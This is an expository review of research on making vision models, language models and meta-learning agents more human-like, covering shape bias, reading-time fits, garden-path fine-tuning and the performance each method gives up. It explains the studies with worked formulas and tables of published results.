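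The comparison between shape and texture is uneven because the methods don't remove them equally well. By the researchers' measurements, smoothing leaves about half of the texture in a picture, while shuffling 36 tiles leaves less than a fifth of the shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling even if it relied on both cues equally. The comparison between people and networks doesn't have this problem, since both saw the same pictures. People lost 2% of their accuracy on smoothed pictures, and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%. That network depended on texture more than people do, although texture probably wasn't the cue it depended on most.

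Researchers still use the original test. *The Shape of Events* (2026) applies it to nine versions of a ResNet-34, along with tests on shuffled and rotated patches.

### Large models and a simple blur

Some large models now prefer shape about as strongly as people do. Wolff and colleagues compared several on a benchmark that includes the conflict pictures and 16 other sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The models included ViT-22B, a Google image network with 22 billion weights; OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, here trained on about two billion captioned pictures; and Imagen, a Google model that generates pictures from text and can also classify them.

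| | Shape bias | Error consistency | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP with pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 91% | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures | 96% | 0.37 | 72% |

These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the newest ones may score differently. Scale alone doesn't explain their scores. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million extra pictures, and its shape bias was 21%, the same as the standard version's.

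Other researchers had suggested, based on Imagen's scores, that learning to generate pictures makes a model's vision more like people's. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. To test whether removing detail was enough to make a model's results more human-like, they blurred the pictures given to OpenCLIP without changing its weights. Its shape bias rose from 60% to 96%, the same as people's, and its errors became more like people's than Imagen's were. With the same method, a standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% without retraining.

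Blurring works at least partly because it imitates the participants' eyesight. In a fifth of a second, people take in little fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues filtered pictures to match measurements of how well people see coarse and fine patterns in that time, OpenCLIP's errors matched people's about as well as they did with the best blur. Some of the gap between people and networks on this benchmark therefore arose because the networks saw sharper pictures, not because they had different preferences between cues that both could see.

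The blur cost OpenCLIP six points of accuracy. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable on this benchmark because of how error consistency works. It measures how often a model and a person are right or wrong on the same pictures, corrected for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two observers with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Suppose a person gets 72% of the pictures right, and a model gets 80% right and is wrong only on pictures the person also gets wrong. They agree on 92% of the pictures. The expected agreement is 0.72 × 0.80 + 0.28 × 0.20 = 0.632, so κ is 0.78. If the model gets 90% right, the highest possible κ is 0.44. If it gets every picture right, the actual and expected agreement are both 72%, so κ is 0.

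Wolff and colleagues calculated that no model could score above 0.674 on error consistency with the benchmark's human participants, and that a model would need an accuracy of 67% to reach that score. The limit exists because error consistency counts shared failures as matching humans. Shape bias has no such limit, since a model could name the shape every time and still recognise everything else perfectly.

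The six-point loss was also measured on only 16 broad categories. Blurring would probably reduce performance more where categories differ in fine detail, as dog breeds do, but the researchers didn't test this. The loss is easy to reverse, however, because users get the original model back when they stop blurring the pictures.

### Between recognising pictures and modelling them

Wolff and colleagues showed that generative training isn't necessary for a human-like shape bias, but it might still contribute. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only the training objective, whereas earlier comparisons used models that also differed in size, design and data. A discriminative objective trains a network to name a picture's category, while a generative one trains it to learn which pictures are likely to occur.

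The researchers used a type of network whose outputs serve both purposes. If f_y(x) is the output for category y, then

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ exp(f_k(x))  and  p(x) ∝ Σ exp(f_k(x))

where both sums run over all categories k. Adding the same amount to every output leaves the category probabilities unchanged but makes the picture itself more probable. One network can therefore learn both things, and training maximises

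(1 − α) · log p(y | x) + α · c · log p(x)

where c keeps the two parts at a similar strength. At α = 0 the network only learns to classify, and at α = 1 it only learns what pictures look like. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained eleven networks, with α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and compared them with people on six benchmarks.

The best match lay between the two extremes on all six benchmarks. It was at α = 0.3 for the image regions that people consider important, and at α = 0.8 for predicting how divided people are over ambiguous pictures. It was near the middle for the other four benchmarks: the similarity of distorted image patches, judgements of surface gloss, errors on altered pictures, and the conflict between shape and texture.

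Shape bias rose steadily with α and reached about 70% in the best mixed networks. The researchers' explanation is that a network can often classify a picture from a patch of texture, but to estimate how probable the whole picture is, it has to detect whether the parts fit together. They also used each network to adjust conflict pictures in small steps that raised the probability it assigned to them. With α at 0.3 or more, this made the networks classify the pictures by shape more often, but at α = 0 it had almost no effect.

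It is not very surprising that neither extreme is best, because at α = 1 the network never learns to name categories and so could hardly do best on benchmarks that require a category as the answer. Gloss is a fairer test because the researchers trained a separate classifier on the network's representations. The purely discriminative network beat the purely generative one on gloss, and an even mixture beat both.

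Chang Ortega and colleagues plot accuracy next to human match on four of the benchmarks, but they do not report how much accuracy the best mixtures lose compared with a pure classifier. Their results on conflict pictures do show where the loss becomes large. On that benchmark, they count a network as human-like if it is close to people in both accuracy and shape bias. Shape bias kept rising with α, yet the most human-like network had an α of only 0.5 or 0.6. Above that, the networks must have lost too much accuracy for the extra shape bias to make up for it. This agrees with the researchers' remark that too much generative training weakens a network's ability to categorize.

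Mixed training also takes more computing, since the network must refine sample images in 20 steps for each update. And no single value of α matches people best on every benchmark. A network tuned to match people's uncertainty would be less like them in the parts of an image it focuses on.

### Where texture or colour is the better guide

All these experiments used photographs of objects, and shape is usually a good guide to what an object is. Burgert and colleagues repeated their removal tests on three kinds of image, using a ResNet-50 trained separately on each dataset. On everyday photographs the networks depended most on shape. On medical images they depended more on colour, and on satellite images they lost a lot of accuracy when texture was removed.

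These differences make sense given what the categories are. Seen from above, fields and residential areas have typical surface patterns but no typical outline. In tissue slides and pictures of skin, colour often indicates the diagnosis. Chest X-rays, which are already grey, were the exception among the medical images. A network that relied mainly on shape would probably do worse on most of these tasks, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because Burgert and colleagues removed cues from networks that had already learned to use them. A network trained without texture from the start might learn to use other cues.

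The evidence is less clear on whether a preference for shape hurts fine distinctions within everyday photographs. Hermann and colleagues suggest that ImageNet pushes networks toward texture because it contains many dog breeds with similar shapes. If so, a stronger preference for shape should hurt recognition of breeds most. But the everyday datasets that Burgert and colleagues used included pet breeds and flower species, and smoothing the texture had little effect on those either. Smoothing leaves about half of the texture, which may have been enough to tell the breeds apart.

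The clearest warnings concern medicine. Burgert and colleagues cite a caution from earlier work on photographs of skin lesions that pushing a network toward shape may be counterproductive, because the cues in such images belong together. Gavrikov and Keuper likewise see no obvious reason why a shape preference should help detect melanoma, a skin cancer. It would not necessarily make the network more human-like either, since doctors also use colour to interpret such images. The 96% figure comes from people who saw cats, cars and clocks for a fifth of a second, so it is a poor target for a network that examines skin.

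## Does matching human readers make a language model worse at language?

People read predictable words faster, and a language model's basic task is to predict the next word, so reading times can show how closely a model's predictions match people's. A loss in performance is harder to avoid here than with shape bias, because the match with human readers and ordinary performance both depend on the probabilities the model gives to words.

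### From reading times to a score

A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability in context, so a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. According to surprisal theory, the time a reader needs for a word rises in a straight line with its surprisal. To test a model, researchers record how long people look at each word of a text, or how long they wait before pressing a key to see the next word. They then fit two regressions, which predict each reading time from a weighted sum of the word's features. One uses only the word's length and overall frequency, and the other adds the model's surprisal. The model's score is the average gain in log-likelihood:

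log p(time | length, frequency, surprisal) − log p(time | length, frequency)

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, use the example of a sentence about the city where Elvis Presley was born, which ends with "Tupelo". Suppose a reader who doesn't know this looks at "Tupelo" for 250 milliseconds. Length and frequency alone predict 210, and actual times vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of 80. A small model gives the word a probability of 1 in 4,096, or 12 bits. If the second regression adds 4 milliseconds for every bit above an average of 7, it predicts 230. With normally distributed errors, the gain is

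(40² − 20²) / (2 × 80²) ≈ 0.09

A larger model that has memorised the fact might give "Tupelo" a probability of 1 in 4, or a surprisal of 2 bits. The regression then predicts a reading time of 190 milliseconds. This is further off than the prediction without surprisal, so the gain becomes (40² − 60²) / (2 × 80²) ≈ −0.16, even though the larger model predicts the text better.

The regression fits the number of milliseconds per bit, so halving all of a model's surprisals would not change its score. The score depends on how surprisal varies from word to word, not on its overall level. A model could therefore, in principle, match readers well and still predict text better than they do.

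### Better predictions, then worse matches

At first, language models that predicted text better also matched human readers better. In *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) trained more than two dozen models of four designs on up to 42 million tokens and tested how well they predicted three sets of human reading times. They measured how well each model predicted text by its perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. Models with lower perplexity generally predicted reading times better. After controlling for perplexity, the researchers found that scores on 34 grammar tests were not significantly related to how well a model predicted reading times.

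The trend reversed with larger models. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) compared 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion weights. Within every family, the larger the model, the worse it fitted reading times. Studies that follow a model through training find that the fit also starts to decline after about two billion tokens. Oh and Linzen point out that an English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 (2024) was trained on as many as 15 trillion.

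Rare words explain much of the reversal. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, divided the words in four sets of reading data into five groups by frequency. The link between larger models and poorer fit to reading times was strongest in the rarest group, where larger models gave much lower surprisals and the regressions predicted times that were too short. Learning rare words improved the fit early in training, when models still predicted them badly, and harmed it later. Oh and Schuler had already found that people's names were among the worst cases. The regression compensates for low surprisals on rare words by adding more milliseconds per bit, so it predicts times that are too long for common words such as "and".

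The reversal doesn't appear everywhere. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) tested models with 14 million to 1.4 billion weights on Chinese reading times, and the fit mostly improved with size. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found the opposite for brain scans. But better models are better at predicting other measures of how people process language, including an electrical brain response to words.

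*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) cites those findings and proposes a reason why reading times behave differently. An n-gram model predicts a word by counting how often it follows the previous n − 1 words, so a bigram model uses only one word of context. Michaelov and Levy computed n-gram surprisals from six large text collections. Surprisals based on one previous word or none correlated best with reading times, and longer contexts did progressively worse.

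They then compared three families of neural models at many stages of training. The more a model's surprisals resembled those of a bigram or trigram model, the better they predicted reading times. For the Pythia family, resemblance to bigrams correlated with fit to first-pass reading times (how long readers look at a word before first leaving it) at 0.99 on one dataset and 0.97 on another.

The proposed cause is lack of time. Readers usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds and must start planning that eye movement more than 100 milliseconds earlier. By then the brain has probably not finished working the previous words into the meaning of the sentence. Michaelov and Levy don't claim that people understand language through n-grams, and their evidence is correlational. But if they are right, a model that matched these reading times perfectly would have to ignore most of what it has read,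 at least when predicting the next word.

### Limits and preferences

A language model can differ from human readers because readers have limits that the model lacks. For example, they may have forgotten where Presley was born, or may not have time to use the whole context. A model can also differ in its preferences, favouring a different structure from readers even when both have seen the same words. In "The old man the boat", most people first take "man" as a noun, although it is the verb.

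Copying a limit lowers performance for the same reason that copying any other human failure does. Let p be the true probabilities of the next word and q a model's. The model's average surprisal is

H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where H(p) is the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would face, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when q equals p. A model that copied readers' probabilities exactly would therefore have their perplexity. When the model already predicts better than they do, that is a loss. A preference about structure need not have this effect. If it fits how people actually write, it brings q closer to p.

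Many of the known mismatches between models and human readers look like human limits. Oh and Linzen describe experiments in which passages were repeated, and large models predicted the second copy almost perfectly while people did not. People also lose track of who did what in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", and they sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because "table" is nearer to the verb. Models make such mistakes much less often.

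Garden-path sentences, like the one about the boat, lead readers toward a structure that turns out to be wrong. They are harder to classify because readers may strongly prefer one structure, or may lack the memory to keep two in mind at once.

### Fine-tuning on eye movements

The studies so far compared models of different quality and checked how well each fitted readers. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to fit readers and checked what happened to their quality. Their method repeats three steps:

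1. It finds the regression that best predicts the reading times of a batch of words from their surprisal, length and frequency.
2. It measures the squared error that remains.
3. It adjusts the language model's weights to reduce that error, taking into account that the best regression changes as the surprisals do.

The full objective, which training maximises, is

−(squared error of the best regression) − λ · KL(original ‖ tuned)

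where the second term is a form of regularisation that keeps the tuned model's next-word probabilities close to the original's. Kiegeland and colleagues applied this to the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, which have 117, 345 and 762 million weights. The reading times came from three eye-tracking collections: Dundee (newspaper articles), Provo (short passages of fiction and non-fiction) and ZuCo (Wikipedia sentences and film reviews).

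The table shows the gain in log-likelihood per word for models tested on new text from the collection they had trained on. Gains are in hundredths of a nat (the unit for natural logarithms). Each cell gives the score of the original model, then the best score without the penalty, then the best score with λ = 500.

| Reading data | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 0.78 / 1.11 / 1.02 | 0.68 / 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.63 / 0.98 / 0.81 |
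| Provo | 2.14 / 2.67 / 2.37 | 2.04 / 2.36 / 2.25 | 1.67 / 2.43 / 1.98 |
| ZuCo | 1.41 / 2.26 / 1.98 | 1.37 / 1.94 / 1.78 | 1.17 / 2.12 / 1.58 |

With tests on the other two collections included, the score rose by between 2% and 81% without the penalty and by between 3% and 41% with it. The smallest gains may be noise, because each is measured from the starting score to the best score reached during training. Models trained on random reading times gained up to 9% by the same measure, although their fit mostly declined over training.

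The models got worse at language as they matched human readers better. Perplexity generally rose. Accuracy fell slightly on BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. It also tended to fall on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a short narrative. Kiegeland and colleagues show these losses in charts, without exact figures. The penalty reduced but did not prevent the rise in perplexity and the fall on BLiMP.

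They do report how repetitive the models' own writing became. In text by the original GPT-2 large, 84.8% of the words in a typical passage were different from one another. After training on Dundee, this fell to 67.1% without the penalty and 82.4% with it. But GPT-2 small's text became more repetitive with the penalty than without it on all three collections. On Provo, for example, its share fell from 82.5% to 72.2% without the penalty and 69.5% with it.

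Kiegeland and colleagues also tried weaker penalties. As λ rose from 0 to 500, the increase in perplexity shrank, and so did the gain in human match. Under the strongest penalty, between under half and over three quarters of the gain remained in the table's nine cases. If human match and good prediction depended on separate features, a strong enough penalty should have removed most of the loss and little of the gain. The two therefore seem to conflict at least partly, as we would expect if reading times mostly reflect limits.

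The method may still have made the loss larger than necessary. The objective that Fel and colleagues used for images included a term for the original task, but this one had no term for predicting text. The training data were also tiny, about 1,100 words from Provo and 21,000 from Dundee. The experiment with random reading times could have shown how much such training alone raises perplexity, but Kiegeland and colleagues report only how the random times affected the fit to readers.

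### Training on misleading sentences

In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same method to a narrower target. In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", readers first take "fed" as the main verb, then slow down at "remained", where it becomes clear that someone fed the girl the lamb. They slow down much less if the sentence begins "The girl who was fed the lamb". Language models had predicted only a small part of this slowdown, and some researchers concluded that surprisal couldn't explain it.

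Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned the same three sizes of GPT-2 on about 1,600 words of text containing three kinds of garden-path sentence. The test sentences used different ambiguous verbs and different words at the point where readers slow down. Before training, GPT-2 small predicted 7%, 19% and 15% of the human slowdown for the three kinds, measured one word after the ambiguity ends. Afterwards it predicted 73%, 83% and 73%. A version trained on only one kind also improved on the other two, so it had learned more than one pattern.

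The tuned models also predicted reading times on ordinary prose better, at every model size and on all three collections tested. This improvement does not seem to come only from the models getting worse at predicting text. Weaker models do tend to predict reading times better, but in a further experiment, training that raised perplexity mostly made the fit on ordinary prose worse. That experiment used pairs such as "the reporter that the senator attacked" and "the reporter that attacked the senator". People read "attacked" more slowly in the first, and the leading explanation is that they have to retrieve "the reporter" from further back in memory. The best model learned only 22% of this difference in reading time.

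The table shows perplexity on a set of English stories and BLiMP accuracy for the original models, models trained on garden-path sentences, and models trained on the reporter sentences, in that order.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 53.0 / 80.1 / 70.1 | 82.1% / 80.3% / 78.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 43.8 / 58.8 / 55.5 | 82.7% / 82.2% / 78.8% |
| GPT-2 large | 39.2 / 76.7 / 62.2 | 83.6% / 80.7% / 77.2% |

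Yoshida and colleagues conclude that garden-path training "largely preserved" the models' general abilities. They note that perplexity stays far below 50,257, the value for a model that gives every token the same probability, and that BLiMP accuracy stays far above the 50% expected from guessing. The perplexity comparison is much too lenient, because a model would pass it just by learning which words are common.

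It is fairer to compare the loss with the differences between the original models. GPT-2 large has more than six times as many weights as GPT-2 small, which lowers perplexity from 53.0 to 39.2. Garden-path training raised the large model's perplexity to 76.7, which more than erased the advantage of its size. The retrained large model also scored below the original small model on grammar. GPT-2 small's perplexity rose from 53.0 to 80.1, which means the typical probability it gave the correct next token fell by about a third. "Largely preserved" reasonably describes the grammar scores, especially the medium model's, but not the ability to predict text, which is what these models were built to do.

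The loss may still be avoidable. Garden-path sentences are rare in ordinary prose, so a model could in principle give higher surprisals to the words that mislead readers and leave nearly everything else alone. The objective included a penalty that kept the regression's coefficients near their original values, to stop the model from improving its score by lowering surprisal on other words, but it included nothing to keep the model's other predictions in place. The results for the reporter sentences also suggest that the method caused much of the damage. Training on them raised perplexity by 61% to 78% as much as garden-path training did and lowered grammar scores more, with no general improvement in the match to human readers.

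The two experiments loosely fit the distinction between limits and preferences. Changing a model's expectations reproduced most of the garden-path slowdown and carried over to ordinary reading, as might happen if the slowdown came from a preference about structure. Changing expectations mostly failed to reproduce a difficulty that probably comes from limited memory. But Yoshida and colleagues showed only that a model's probabilities can reproduce the slowdown, not that readers' expectations cause it.

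### A model that forgets

Researchers can also build a human limit into a model directly. Psychologists have long suspected that children's poor memory helps them learn language, because it makes them focus on nearby words and pick out general patterns. A transformer has no such limit, because its attention mechanism can reach any word in its context equally well.

In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) multiplied each attention weight by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks with distance, so that words further back have less influence. They trained small models, with 13.7 million parameters, on 10 million or 100 million words of mostly speech and children's text. For each model with this forgetting, they trained another without it, using the same starting parameters and the same order of training data.

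When the models' memory began to fade from the most recent token, they got slightly worse and made spelling errors. People remember the last few words almost perfectly, so Thamma and Heilbron added a buffer of about three to seven words before the fading starts. With the buffer, the forgetting models predicted text slightly but consistently better than otherwise identical models without forgetting, with perplexity improving by about 2% with 100 million words of training. Grammar scores on BLiMP rose by 1.0 points with the smaller training set and 2.3 with the larger, and scores didn't fall significantly on any type of grammatical test.

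Yet the forgetting models predicted reading times worse, on both datasets tested and with both amounts of training, and the cause is unknown. The usual explanation is that models have memorised too much about rare words, and so underestimate how long people take to read them. That doesn't account for this result. The extra errors did fall mainly on rare words, but the models didn't underestimate the reading times for those words.

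This result complicates the claim that copying a human limit must reduce a model's ability. Most grammatical links in a sentence are between nearby words, so forgetting distant words gave the models a useful inductive bias when data were scarce, much as the second view predicts. Thamma and Heilbron expect the benefit to shrink with billions of words of training. "More human-like" can also mean two things, since the models had a more human-like memory but matched human behaviour less well.

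Other studies had found that a bias toward recent words improves the fit to reading times, so how a model forgets may matter. *Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of memory limit in small transformers, using three training sets and six collections of reading times. Some limits depended on the distance between words and others on the content of the words in between. The content-based limits fitted readers best, but none was significantly better than an ordinary transformer. When the strength of the limit changed during training, some models did better on grammar, but models with a fixed limit predicted reading times better. Whatever its effect on learning, adding a human-like memory limit therefore seems to be an unreliable way to make a model better at predicting reading times.

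### Larger models

All these interventions used models with fewer than 800 million weights, while the largest model that Oh and Schuler compared with readers had 66 billion. The results don't show whether the losses would grow with size. After garden-path training, perplexity rose by 51% in GPT-2 small, 34% in the medium model and 96% in the large one, whose results also varied most between training runs. A larger model has learned more information that readers lack, so its predictions could worsen more if it matched them, but it also has more capacity to store human expectations separately from its own predictions.

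*To Words and Beyond* uses a method that might let a model match human readers without getting worse at predicting words. This 2026 study fine-tuned large language models on a few hundred examples to estimate how long people take to read a sentence. The estimates correlated strongly with measured reading times and beat those based on simple features. The models gave a reading time directly, whereas the GPT-2 experiments derived it from the surprisal of each word. A model could therefore give "Tupelo" a high probability and still estimate that most readers will slow down there.

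A strong correlation can't show whether the fine-tuning damaged other abilities. But estimating human difficulty as a separate task doesn't inherently require a model to predict text any worse. Such estimates may be enough for a developer who only wants to know where readers will struggle, though they would not make the model itself generalise as people do.

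## What happens on tasks that do not suit human expectations?

Most of the tests so far looked for losses on tasks chosen for their usefulness, such as naming objects or predicting text. Human expectations suit many such tasks, so good results on them can't rule out losses elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues found that people describe patterns of coloured tiles briefly, and they used the same patterns to build a more direct test. They made one set of puzzles that fits people's expectations and a similar set that doesn't, then measured how pushing a model toward those expectations changed its performance on both.

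### Two sets of boards

Each puzzle is a 4 × 4 board of red and white tiles, which allows 2¹⁶ = 65,536 boards. To find the boards people expect, the researchers used Gibbs sampling with people, the method Harrison and colleagues had applied to the colour of lavender. A participant saw a board with one tile covered and chose the colour that would fit "a very simple rule". The next participant saw the resulting board with a different tile covered. The researchers ran 100 such chains with 272 participants, and each chain went over the whole board 15 times. They kept the 500 boards that came up most often.

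For the second set, the researchers replaced the participants with a small neural network. They trained it on the human boards to predict a covered tile from the other 15, and its accuracy exceeded 99%. Starting from random boards, they then used it to recolour one tile at a time, sampling each colour from the network's predicted probabilities. This process passes through many boards unlike the 500 human ones, and on those boards the network's own inductive bias partly determines the colours. The machine boards had 7.4 red tiles on average and the human boards 8.4, a difference that was not statistically significant.

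In the game, every tile is covered except one red one. The player uncovers tiles until all the red ones are showing, and tries to uncover as few white ones as possible. Some boards are harder than others, so the researchers compared each player with a simple strategy of picking covered tiles at random next to known red ones. The score is

z = (w − m) / s

where w is the number of white tiles the player uncovered, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that number over 1,000 runs of the simple strategy. If the strategy uncovers four white tiles on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, a player who uncovers one scores −2. Lower scores are better.

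The machine player, or agent, was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one move to the next. It learned by trial and error over a million games. Its weights changed only between games, so within a game it had to use its memory to infer the board's pattern. This makes the training a form of meta-learning, in which each board is a small learning task.

People did better on the human boards than on the machine boards. The agent did better on the machine boards, even though it had trained only on human ones. Both differences were significant (p < 0.0001).

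In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) made two sets of 7 × 7 boards. They generated one set from simple rules that produce chains, trees and loops, and the comparison set with a neural network. People did better on the rule-based boards than on the comparison boards, while agents did better on the comparison boards. People also did better on comparison boards that happened to obey the rules than on the other comparison boards, but agents did not. Even without practice, people beat the agents on both sets, so this experiment gives no sign that human expectations put people at a disadvantage.

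The larger follow-up does give some evidence of this. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested eight rules, including symmetry, copying and zigzags, and trained separate agents on each kind of board. People beat the agents on the boards that followed the rule for seven of the eight rules, and the agents beat people on the comparison boards for seven of the eight, though the agents' lead on comparison boards was not significant when all eight rules were pooled. People did no better on symmetrical boards than on the matching comparison boards, perhaps because symmetry was hard to recognise from a few uncovered tiles.

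### Adding descriptions to the training

To make the agent on the 4 × 4 boards more human-like, Kumar and colleagues gave it a second task. While it played, it also had to predict a description of the whole hidden board. Training minimised

game loss + c · (mean squared error of the predicted description)

where each description takes the form of a list of numbers, and c, which sets the weight of the second task, was about 0.49. The researchers compared four kinds of description:

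- **Human language.** Between 9 and 12 people described each board in their own words, often mentioning lines, letters or shapes.
- **Literal language.** A template listed the row and column of every red tile.
- **Programs with a library.** DreamCoder, a system that searches for short programs, looked for instructions that would draw the board by moving a pen. It saved sequences that it used often as new commands.
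- **Programs without a library.** DreamCoder did the same with only its basic commands, such as moving forward and turning left.

A language model turned each text into 768 numbers, and the network that guides DreamCoder's search produced the numbers for the programs. Boards that people could describe briefly also tended to have short programs when DreamCoder had a library, but not when it lacked one. Some of the saved commands corresponded to human concepts, including one that drew the figure a participant called a "U shape".

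The table compares the original agent with agents trained on an extra prediction task. The last row is a control in which the agent had to predict the tile colours directly.

| What the agent also predicted | Score on human boards | Score on machine boards | Which boards it did better on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human language | Improved | Got worse | Human |
| Literal language | Improved | Improved | Machine |
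| Programs with a library | Improved | Got worse | Human |
| The tiles themselves | Improved | Improved | No significant difference |

With human language, the agent improved significantly on human boards (p < 0.0001) and scored highest of all the agents there. The evidence that it got worse on machine boards was weaker (p = 0.021). With programs but no library, the agent did slightly better on human boards than on machine boards, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

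The literal descriptions contain everything needed to redraw the board, yet unlike the human descriptions, they did not give the agent a human pattern of success and failure. Kumar and colleagues think this is because human language and library programs compress the board with abstract concepts, which the agent picks up by learning to predict the descriptions and programs.

### When a loss counts as success

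For most developers, a worse score on machine boards would be an unwanted side effect. Kumar and colleagues count it as evidence that the method worked. An extra training signal often makes an agent better at everything, as the literal descriptions did, and such an improvement says nothing about whether the agent now expects what people expect. They therefore looked for a selective change, and measured it by the gap

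G = z(machine boards) − z(human boards)

which is larger when the agent does relatively better on human boards.

The gap G can grow without any loss of performance. Suppose an agent scores −0.5 on human boards and −0.9 on machine boards, where lower is better, so G is −0.4. If the scores change to −1.3 and −0.7, G rises to 0.6, and the agent has improved on human boards but got worse on machine ones. G also rises to 0.6 if the scores change to −1.9 and −1.3, an improvement on both. And it rises to 0.6 if the score on human boards stays the same and the score on machine boards worsens to +0.1. A large gap therefore doesn't show whether the agent got worse on machine boards, so it has to be read together with the two scores.

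If matching humans also meant copying their failures, the agent would have to get worse wherever it started out better than people, so a loss of performance would be part of the definition of "human-like". The gap measure does not require this loss, so whether it occurs can be tested.

The test suggests that predicting human language made the agent worse at machine boards, although the comparison with the original agent is not quite fair. The researchers tuned the agents with an extra prediction separately from the original agent, and ended up with quite different training settings, such as batches of 256 steps instead of 16. Comparing the agents that predicted human and literal language is safer because they shared their settings. The drop in performance also looks larger in that comparison, because predicting literal language made the agent better at machine boards.

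This loss seems to have occurred because the human descriptions led the agent to expect lines and shapes that the machine boards often lack. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't explain it, because the theorem concerns an average over all 65,536 boards. Most of those are patternless and belong to neither set, so an agent could improve on both sets while getting worse on boards that nobody uses. The agents that predicted literal descriptions did improve on both sets.

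A more careful method might have avoided the loss. Every agent trained only on human boards, and nothing in the objective protected performance on other boards. The researchers wanted to see a selective change, so they had no reason to prevent one.

The domain is also tiny. Collecting descriptions of 500 boards with 16 tiles each cost $1,844, and Kumar and colleagues warn that covering a larger environment could become prohibitively expensive. They suggest training a model on a small number of human descriptions and using it to generate the rest. DreamCoder needs a new set of basic commands for every domain. Kumar and colleagues expect abstract concepts to help in areas such as mathematics and planning, but the experiment doesn't test this, or whether agents there would show a similar loss of performance on tasks that don't suit human expectations.

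### Meta-learning as a way to install a prior

Descriptions are an indirect way to pass on human expectations. A developer who can write those expectations down as a probability distribution can instead draw training tasks from it. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, explain why this works with the example of a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, measuring 16, 12 and 15 centimetres. Suppose the average lengths of insect species are normally distributed around 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2. Bayes' rule then gives the best estimate for the species as

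(10/3² + 43/2²) / (1/3² + 3/2²) ≈ 13.8 centimetres

where 43 is the sum of the three lengths. The estimate is a little below the insects' own average of 14.3 because most species are smaller.

Suppose a network trains on thousands of species drawn from this distribution. For each species, it sees a few lengths and gives probabilities for the next. Predictions from Bayes' rule score best on average, so training pushes the network toward them. The choice of training tasks sets the prior, so nobody has to program it.

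The same prior makes the network's estimates worse for species that don't fit it. If three insects average 30 centimetres, the formula gives 27.4. Data from more insects would correct the error if the network still followed Bayes' rule so far from the lengths it was trained on, but that isn't guaranteed.

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used this idea to give a network a preference for simple grammatical rules:

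1. **Defining the bias.** They took a probabilistic model that builds rules for strings of letters out of basic operations, such as joining and repeating. One rule might be "A, then one or more Cs, then F or B", which allows ACF and ACCB. Rules that need fewer operations are more probable.
2. **Drawing tasks.** They sampled many rules from the model, and strings that follow each rule. The strings that follow one rule make up a "formal language".
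3. **Meta-learning.** In each of 25,000 rounds, they copied the network, trained the copy on some strings from one language, and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network so that the next copy would learn better.

If each copy takes one training step, the last stage looks for starting weights θ that minimise the average over languages of

L_test(θ − α · ∇L_train(θ))

where L_train and L_test are the errors on the two sets of strings and α is the size of the step. The expression in brackets gives the copy's weights after training. The procedure therefore doesn't reward starting weights that already predict the strings well. It rewards weights from which a little training goes a long way.

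The researchers tested the network on 56 formal languages that other scientists had used to test a Bayesian program. The program learned many of them from ten or fewer examples, but took between a minute and a week on each. The meta-trained network needed about as many examples as the program, but took at most five minutes. An otherwise identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples.

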